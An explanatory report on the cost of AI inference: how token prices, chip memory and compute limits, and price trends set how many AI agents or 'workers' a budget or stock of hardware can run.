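# How inference cost shapes the number and capability of AI workers

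## What an AI worker is and what running one costs

Inference is running a trained AI model to do work, such as answering a question, fixing a program or summarising a contract. It takes chips, electricity and money for as long as the work lasts. Anyone with a fixed budget or stock of chips can therefore run only a limited number of AI systems at once, and has to decide how much computation each can use for its task. Estimates of how many "AI workers" a stock of hardware could supply depend on these costs and are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the hardware of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could supply about 7 million in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

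### Tokens, copies and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, spaces or punctuation marks. On average, 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. According to *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the chip research institute imec, the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the whole calculation on the slightly longer text. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 of these rounds, which is why cost rises with the number of tokens.

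A developer first has to train the model, which means adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output. 冀 (2026), in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里*, an article on China's prospects in the inference market, compares training to a dragon boat with tens of thousands of rowers. All the chips adjust one model together, and if one falls behind, the rest must wait. Inference is more like a restaurant chain. Once the recipe is settled, the owner can open many branches, and no branch has to wait for another.

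A company can copy an AI model's trained weights at almost no cost, which it cannot do with a human worker's skills. Epoch AI, which calls this property "train-once-deploy-many", notes in an essay that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A company that trained its model on 30,000 GPUs could use the same chips to run 1,000 copies on 30 GPUs each. One copy can serve many users at the same time, so the number of jobs in progress is usually much larger than the number of copies.

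An agent is a model that runs in a loop, often for hundreds of steps. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, looks at the result and continues. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one continuously running session as one agent. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation, and a group of agents working together uses about 15 times as many.

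### The arithmetic behind each token

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out. Hence the rule of thumb:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP for each token, and a 1,000-token answer from it takes 200 trillion.

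The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the network contains many parallel blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then be many times the active number, but only the active ones require arithmetic. Outsiders have to guess the active number for closed models. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Any count of workers based on that guess has the same sixfold uncertainty.

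Training takes more compute per token than inference. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives six FLOP per parameter for each training token. Two are for running the model forward, as in inference, and the other four are for working out how each parameter should change. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as inference on 30 trillion tokens. Google's models reportedly handled 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, so 30 trillion was about one day of its traffic. Inference on a heavily used model therefore soon takes more compute in total than training did.

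The two-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to the earlier text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. The textbook gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T ÷ 8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model, the count of numbers that represent each token. For a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else once the text reaches some 64,000 tokens. An agent's text can easily reach that length when it includes a large body of code, and the compute per token is then about double what the rule gives. Some newer designs change the ratio, so the rule works best as a first approximation for short texts.

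### The basic identity

One division underlies every estimate of an AI workforce:

number of workers = computation available per hour ÷ computation one worker needs per hour

The compute one worker needs per hour is the number of tokens the model uses to do an hour of human work, multiplied by the FLOP per token. If the model with 100 billion active parameters uses a million tokens to do that work, one worker needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour. An owner with 1,000 chips, each delivering 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, would have 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per hour, enough for 1,800 workers. If the model were ten times as large and used the same number of tokens, the chips would support 180.

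The word "useful" matters in that example because chips run well below their advertised speed. *How much AI inference can we do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does the same division with the advertised speed. Nvidia's A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, and the post assumes GPT-4 needs 560 billion FLOP per token, so one chip would produce about 560 tokens per second. The post calls this much too high, because moving the parameters through the chip's memory takes longer than the arithmetic. In its count of OpenAI's workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Companies also use only some of their chips for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes how OpenAI uses some of its chips for research and training and the rest to serve its users. For the worker count, Epoch AI assumed that about 44% of the chips do inference.

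Comparisons between AI workers and human employees also have to account for hours, because chips can run day and night. The 1,800 AI workers above are the number running at any moment. Over 24 hours they do 43,200 hours of work, as much as 5,400 people do in an eight-hour day. Li and Bye compare a 168-hour week with a 40-hour working week, so they calculate that an agent running nonstop supplies the hours of about 4.2 full-time employees. Two estimates can differ by a factor of three or four just because one makes this adjustment and the other doesn't.

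The identity also works in money: the number of workers is the budget per hour divided by the cost of one worker per hour. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1 to $10. The table shows what $1,000 an hour buys at that price, with a third row for a model that reasons at much greater length.

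| Tokens per hour of human work | Cost per worker-hour | Workers for $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | $10 | 100 |
| 10 million | $100 | 10 |

The budget is the same in each row. It is enough to run a thousand workers that think briefly or ten that each think a hundred times as long. Which is better depends on whether the extra thinking improves the results on the task.

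Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents at a cost of $1.3 million a month, or about $13,000 each, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. An optimised set-up would have cut the bill to $300,000, or $3,000 each. At that rate, $1.3 million would have paid for more than 430 agents. These are costs per agent rather than per worker, because the bill does not show how much work each agent finished.

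### What counts as an AI worker

An AI worker is the amount of running AI that does as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. It is a unit of work, as horsepower is a unit of power, so a hundred AI workers may not be able to do everything a hundred people can.

People tend to forget the second half of the definition. Suppose an accountant spends 30 hours a week on work that a model can do and 10 hours on work that it cannot, such as calming a worried client. A thousand AI workers could do the 30 hours of work many times over, but the accountant would still have to do the other 10. Epoch AI attaches the same condition to its figure of 7 million "digital workers". The figure does not mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can still do many tasks that AI cannot do at any price. On the other hand, the figure may understate AI's effect,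 because AI will also do some things that no person could.

"As much as one person" also needs a measure, and two are in use. One converts a person's thinking into tokens. At about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to some 240,000 tokens. The other counts the tokens a model needs to finish tasks that people have been timed on. For the software tasks above, that gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day. The second measure is sounder because it ties the count to finished work, but it covers only the kinds of task that someone has timed.

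An AI agent's running time is a poor measure of how much work it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and heavy users at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it produces. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. An agent-workday may therefore be worth more or less than one AI worker, and OpenAI's figures do not show which.

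### Why the number matters

The economic argument starts from the premise that a shortage of labour limits growth. Chip makers can double the stock of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human population can grow. If AI could do everything that people do, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and so could the economy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole, so both more than doubled.

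In its essay on train-once-deploy-many, Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the computation spent on running the model, T is the computation spent on training it, and c measures how well extra training can replace inference. Earlier work puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling I alone doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice the work. Doubling T as well produces a better model that gets more out of each unit of inference, so output quadruples if c is 1. Extra training can replace inference only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and the calculation doesn't include any fall in prices as output grows.

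There are good reasons not to overestimate the effect. Seven million workers is about 1% of the world's working population or less, too few to transform the economy even if they could do every job. There may also be too little paid work for the agents that the coming chips could run, a question Li and Bye leave open.

A few million AI workers would far outnumber the humans in AI research. Epoch AI reckons that the leading AI companies together have on the order of 10,000 employees, so even a few tens of thousands of AI workers would exceed them. If those workers made models better or cheaper to run, the next round of workers would be more numerous still. Some acceleration has already happened. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings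 that Anthropic's models are now getting better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Research also does not speed up in proportion to the number of workers, because experiments need chips as well and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

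Someone has to check this work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each hour of AI work, 600 AI workers keep 100 reviewers busy full-time. Automatic checking also costs money. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference being monitored, though the share varies considerably with the kind of work. At that rate, a budget that would run 100 agents without monitoring runs about 83 with it.

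### A few expensive minds or many cheap ones

*Counting AGIs* (2024), another LessWrong post, argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is expensive to run, there will be few copies and the world just after its arrival will look much as it did before. The post argues that there could be hundreds of millions of copies and a sudden transformation if AGI is cheap to run. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

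A few thousand very able AI systems would hardly show up in employment statistics, but a company could put all of them to work on AI research, where that is a large number. A few very able systems and many less able ones can also exist side by side, since the same chips can run a small number of large models or a much larger number of small ones.

Finding out which case applies takes several steps, in order. The estimator first finds the price of a token, of a finished task and of a fixed level of ability, then works out how many agents real chips can serve given their memory limits. The next step is to choose how much computation to use for each task, which sets the cost of a worker and allows a comparison with a person's wage. The estimate also has to allow for the ways developers make a capable model cheaper to run. The estimator can then count the workers and judge whether the best ability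 will come as a few costly systems or many cheap ones. The answer determines how much checking the work will need, who or what can do the checking, and which safeguards and rules fit.

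## Finding the right price: per token, per task and for a fixed level of ability

The $10 per million tokens in the worker calculation above is a list price, the rate a developer publishes for its model. People often confuse it with two other prices. One is the cost of finishing a task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. The other is the price of a fixed level of ability, which is the lowest price on a given date for a model that performs as well as some earlier model.

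These prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose a law firm uses the best available model to look for problems in contracts. The numbers below are invented.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per contract | Cost per contract | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, best model | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 70% |
| Year 2, best model | $5 | 1 million | $5.00 | 95% |
| Year 2, small model | $1 | 100,000 | $0.10 | 70% |

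After a year, the best model's list price per token has halved, and the price of finding 70% of the problems has fallen to a tenth of what it was. But the firm now spends five times as much per contract, because it wants the better result and the new model uses ten times as many tokens to get it.

### From the list price to the cost of a task

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens cost several times as much, and the model's reasoning counts as output even if the user never sees it. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, compared mid-2026 list prices using a task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. The last column assumes that three attempts in four succeed and that the buyer retries until one does.

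| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | One attempt | Finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.20 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.66 | $0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.26 | $0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.13 | $0.18 |
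| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | $1.25 | $4.25 | $0.13 | $0.17 |

Such tables go out of date within months. OpenAI has since cut Luna's price by 80%, according to the Fortune article *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Luna now costs $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, if the cut applied equally to both.

The calculation behind the last column is:

cost of a finished task = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

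Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate assumes that somebody notices each failure at no cost, and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Neither assumption is safe, because failures take time to find and repair, and a model that lacks the ability for a task may fail every time. PitchBook puts the cost of a failure at $17. Suppose Mythos 5 succeeds 90% of the time on some task and Muse Spark 65%. The tokens for each finished task cost $1.33 with Mythos 5 and $0.19 with Muse Spark. But Mythos 5 fails once for every nine successes, which adds $1.89 per finished task, while Muse Spark fails about once for every two successes, which adds $9.15. The totals are about $3.20 for Mythos 5 and $9.30 for Muse Spark, so Muse Spark costs nearly three times as much per finished task despite its much lower list price.

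### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

In 2025, Epoch AI used six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to measure how the price of a fixed level of ability changes. For each benchmark, it chose scores that leading models had reached, found later models that reached the same scores for less, and fitted a trend to the prices. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions falling 40-fold a year. Across all the scores and benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

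Epoch AI warned that the fastest price falls had occurred in the most recent year and might not last. Converting a fall over a short period into a yearly rate can also give extreme figures. A tenfold fall in four months converts to a thousandfold fall per year, even if the price then stays flat for the other eight months.

The study priced tokens without counting how many each model used. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when they cost less per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the cheapest provider's token prices on each date by Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model had used. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, for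 April 2024 to November 2025.

For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was also about 5 a year, but it was based on only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval ran from a modest rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The evidence is therefore weakest for software, where agents do much of their work.

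Gundlach and colleagues also divided the fall among three causes. They began with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the hardware costs, and a falling price should mostly reflect better technology. On the science questions the cost of a given score fell 4.6 times a year among these models. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and more efficient designs. The rest is competition, which they estimated from how much faster prices fell for closed models than for open ones. Their figures for all models together imply a factor of roughly 1.2:

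1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.2 (competition) ≈ 5.4

On the mathematics problems, the same division gives factors of about 1.4 for hardware, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The algorithm factor is about the same on both tests, so it is safer to project forward. Competition can lower a price only until the seller has no margin left.

Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026, this time measuring the cost per question. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of a given score falls by a factor of 13 a year, or 47% a quarter. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, Luna did as well for $0.0004. The price falls fastest when a model first reaches a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slows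 to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability, until competitors catch up.

A buyer who stays with one model sees little of this decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that list prices for existing text and code models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjustment for ability, prices across the market fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), almost entirely because new models offered more ability at similar prices. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of Luna was therefore unusual.

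The fall also comes in steps. Half of the change in Zhu's index came in two months when important new models appeared, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A 13-fold yearly fall is a 92% drop, far more than Zhu's 40%, but the two studies measure different things. Zhu tracked token prices across the range of models on sale. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, which also falls when a new model needs fewer tokens. Buyers get the faster rate only if they keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough.

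Even then, an equal score may not mean equal ability. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions during training. In one version of the calculation, leaving out those six reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32%. A cheap model that matches an older, more expensive one only because it memorised part of the test will do worse at real work.

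### Why the best results cost more

The price of the best available result has gone up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the model with the top score at the time on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Much of the progress on the science questions came from this extra spending, since scores improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant. Spending made much less difference for mathematics and software. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test.

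Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. Ord, a philosopher, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, which users would then have to pay for every time they run it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on little data. Both can be right, because buyers who always want the newest level of ability may keep paying the extra cost even if it is temporary for each level.

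Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects such buyers to set the trend. In August it forecast that the inference cost of an agent's workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028. It reasons that cheaper tokens lead companies to build more complicated products, which use more tokens and often more expensive ones.

A fivefold rise by the end of 2028 means costs roughly double each year. If token prices halved over the same period, each workflow would have to use ten times as many tokens to produce that rise. This is possible, as Gartner reported in March that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. But the August forecast includes no calculation that others could check, and Gartner sells advice to the companies that would face these costs. The forecast also describes workflows that become more ambitious over time, so it gives no reason to expect the same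 work to cost five times as much in 2028.

### What firms paid in 2026

List prices do not show what buyers spend. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks the average price that American firms pay per million tokens. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that this effective price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Roytburg reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell 38% to $0.48 for OpenAI and 22% to $0.90 for Anthropic, the two largest sellers.

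An average like this can fall even if no seller changes a price. Suppose firms pay $1.50 per million tokens for frontier models and $0.30 for standard ones. If frontier models supply 53% of the tokens, the average is about $0.94. If their share drops to 45%, the average is $0.84, about 10% lower, even though a firm that keeps using the same model pays the same price as before.

The shares in that example come from Ramp's data, in which frontier models supplied 53% of tokens at their peak in August and 45% by September, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the fall in the effective price to both price cuts and switching to cheaper models, but Ramp does not give the size of each effect. The frontier share was still higher in September than at the start of July, so a move away from frontier models cannot by itself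 explain the fall in price over that period.

An estimate of AI workers depends on why the average price fell. A 41% cut in a model's price lets the same budget buy about 70% more of the same work. If the average fell because buyers switched to a less able model, the budget buys more tokens, but that model may not finish the same tasks.

### How price differs from cost

Ramp's $0.68 is far below most of the list prices above, partly because firms use cheaper models and partly because of cached input. An agent sends the model much the same text at every step, with a little added each time. The provider can store its work on the repeated part and charge less for it, typically about a tenth of the normal input price according to Gundlach and colleagues. Take a million tokens at Sol's list prices, of which 90% are cached input, 8% new input and 2% output:

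| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 900,000 | $0.50 | $0.45 |
| New input | 80,000 | $5.00 | $0.40 |
| Output | 20,000 | $30.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | $1.45 |

Zhu, like many who compare prices, assumes three input tokens for every output token and no caching. Under those assumptions, a million tokens from Sol cost $11.25, nearly eight times as much. Anyone who applies that figure to an agent that mostly rereads its own files will greatly underestimate the number of AI workers.

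A seller's price also includes a margin, and outsiders rarely know how large it is. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) argues that the margin on early reasoning models was large. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then charged $0.55 for its own reasoning model, R1. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. The comparison does show that reasoning can be cheap, but it can't establish what o1 cost OpenAI to run, because R1 was a different model and DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin or a loss.

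Prices can also be below cost. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses tokens that would cost $1,000 at list prices. If the provider's own cost is 30% of the list price, it spends $300 on this customer and loses $100. Lighter users or investors may cover the loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that such subsidies may account for part of the measured fall in AI prices, which would mean that costs have fallen more slowly than prices. Subsidies can also end. In January, Gartner said it expected higher costs in customer service, partly because of AI vendors' shift from subsidised growth to profit.

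The right price can also depend on the time of day. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour and has to pay for them around the clock. If a server costs $30 an hour and can produce 100 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.30 when the server is fully busy and $0.75 when it is 40% busy. Providers therefore have reason to charge more at peak times and to discount batch work, which can wait until chips are free. If computing capacity were short, the peak rate would apply for more hours of the day.

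A developer that runs its own model pays the cost of running it rather than the list price. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $600 of inference a day, measured at list prices, so its actual spending was probably lower. The chips still had an opportunity cost, because OpenAI could have used them to serve paying customers.

### Choosing a price for an estimate

The following steps lead to a usable figure. The example is a company that wants an agent to fix faults in its software.

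1. Decide who pays. A customer should use the price it will actually be charged, after discounts. For a company that owns the chips, the right figure is its cost. The price of an open-weight model of similar size gives outsiders a rough idea of that cost. The software company is a customer.
2. Set the level of ability with a test on real work, and find the cheapest model that passes. Here the company tries several models on 50 old faults. Sol is the cheapest that fixes enough of them, with a success rate of 80%.
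3. Count the cached input, new input and output separately. Each attempt uses 2 million tokens in the proportions of the caching example, so it costs $2.90.
4. Divide by the success rate, then add the cost of failures. Dividing $2.90 by 0.8 gives about $3.63 per repaired fault. There is one failure for every four successes, so if a failure costs $17 to find and put right, the total is $7.88.
5. For a future date, use a trend that matches the question. If the company will be content with today's ability, Zhu's 40% fall would bring the $3.63 of tokens down to about $2.20 in a year, and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall would bring it down to $0.28. If it will always use the newest model on harder faults, Gartner's forecast implies about $7.

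The range from $0.28 to $7 is wide because it covers two plans. A company that has chosen one can drop part of the range and should treat the rest as its uncertainty. Each failure still costs $17 when tokens get cheaper. If the tokens cost $0.28, failures would make up more than 90% of the total cost, and a more reliable model would save the company more than a cheaper one.

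## Working out how many agents a set of chips can serve

Companies that buy AI services can work from prices, but companies that own chips, and anyone estimating how many agents the world could run, need to know how many agents a set of chips can serve. As the A100 example showed, an estimate based only on a chip's rated speed is far too high. A better method is to calculate how long each step's arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move the data from memory, then use the longer time.

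### Reading the input and writing the output

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can work on all its tokens in parallel. They read the model's weights from memory once and use them for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights.

In the second stage, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chips must read the weights again for every token. They finish the small amount of arithmetic for one token long before the next weights arrive. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second.

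Decode would be even slower without the KV cache. For each token, the model calculates sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in the cache so that the model does not have to recalculate them for the entire text whenever it adds a token. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the input, and decode adds one entry for each output token. But the cache takes up memory, and the chips must read all of it to generate each new token, so each token takes longer to generate as the text grows.

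Epoch AI's May 2026 model of the world's inference capacity gives figures for both stages. It assumes that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. At its rated speed, the rack performs 720 quadrillion FLOP per second and reads 576 terabytes per second from memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB, at half a byte per parameter.

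Processing an input of 8,000 tokens takes 512 trillion FLOP by the two-FLOP rule, or 0.7 milliseconds. Attention raises the time to about 1 millisecond. In decode, the parameter arithmetic for one token takes less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, while reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds.

### Why chips serve many users at once

The rack can use one reading of the weights for many users, so providers batch requests together and generate one token for each request every time the rack reads the weights. Serving one user requires a 500 GB read per token, but when 1,000 users share that read, each token's share is 0.5 GB.

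Users cannot share a KV cache the way they share the weights, because each has a different text. In Epoch AI's example, a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so it averages about 8,500 tokens while the model is writing. Its cache takes about 265 MiB, or 278 million bytes. At around 1,800 users, the rack spends as long reading caches as reading weights.

Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to make it smaller. With the compressed cache, attention during decode takes three to four times as much arithmetic as in an ordinary design of the same shape. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

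Providers put those idle units to use in another way too. While one batch is in decode and waiting for memory, the rack can start on the prefill of the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time. For a batch of B users, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Epoch AI's figures are:

arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

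memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The 869 is the time it takes to read the weights about 1,000 times, and it doesn't depend on the number of users. The two times are equal when B is 869. The table applies the formulas to different batch sizes.

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic time (ms) | Memory time (ms) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Speed per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
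| 1 | 1.5 | 870 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 750 | 1,119 | 447,000 | 890 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,869 | 667,000 | 67 |

Up to 869 users, adding more slows each user only a little. Going from 100 to 500 users raises the rack's output fourfold and slows each user by less than a fifth. Beyond 869, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so the rack's output stops growing and each new user slows the others. Longer texts lower this threshold, to 130 users with 25,000 tokens of input, because the arithmetic grows faster than the memory traffic.

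The first row is somewhat too pessimistic because Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, and with few users the rack can skip the experts that none of their tokens need. With about 100 users or more, nearly every expert is in use.

Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time the main model's weights are read. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but only while memory is the bottleneck.

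### From rated speed to real speed

Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives about 640,000 tokens per second for the rack. This is close to the 667,000 in the table because speculative decoding does not raise throughput once arithmetic is the limit.

Real systems fall short of their rated speeds, so Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference experiments. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and communication and scheduling added 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the rack's output from 640,000 to about 400,000 tokens per second. Most of the drop comes from the slower arithmetic, which alone would lower the output to 416,000. The 5-millisecond delay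 also rules out the highest speeds per user in the table, because it limits the system to at most 200 passes a second.

The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation, because even the largest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips. Before the correction, the model overestimated the output of the test runs by a factor of five on average, though the error was smaller for runs with high output.

At 400,000 tokens per second, one rack can serve about 11,400 users at 35 tokens per second each. Epoch AI treats 35 as a rough minimum for acceptable service, because several leading models ran at about 30 to 60 in its spot checks.

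### What the world's Blackwell chips could serve

Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips includes the GB200 and the newer GB300. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these two chips, or some 48,000 racks, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second all of them could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing its totals by 35 tokens per second gives the number of texts, or streams, that the model could write at once at that speed.

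| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The same chips support one-fortieth as many streams with 128,000-token inputs as with 8,000-token inputs. The input is only 16 times as long, but the attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the length because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

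Agents belong in the lower rows because their requests are long. On OpenRouter, a model marketplace, the average request has about 6,000 input tokens, but requests from coding agents average around 25,000, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. The average prompt has also grown roughly fourfold, according to an OpenRouter finding cited by Nvidia. Using a chip's capacity in a test with short chats to estimate how many agents it can serve could overstate the number by a factor of 40.

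The penalty should be smaller for an agent whose provider manages the cache well. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the rack has to process all 128,000 input tokens to produce 1,000 output tokens. In practice, a provider that has kept the cache from the agent's previous step can skip most of the prefill, which is why cached input is cheaper.

In the best case, there would be no prefill and memory bandwidth would set the limit. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is about 4.2 GB. A stream generating 35 tokens per second reads the whole cache for each token, which takes 147 GB per second of bandwidth. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, and after allowing for the weights, a GB200 rack could support about 1,000 such streams, compared with the average of about 300 that the table implies. The same calculation for short requests gives about 16,000 streams, so the long context would reduce the number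 by a factor of about 15, in proportion to the length of the cache.

The GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of fast memory, which leaves room for about 3,000 caches of 4.2 GB once the weights are loaded. An agent waiting for a program to finish, or for a person to approve its next step, needs no bandwidth, but its cache still takes up memory. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations take up so much fast memory that providers have to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. When the agent resumes, they have to bring its cache back quickly or do the prefill again.

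The number of agents also depends on the model. Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Kimi K2.6 sells at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve, and the same chips could run about 150 million streams of it with short inputs or 4 million with long ones.

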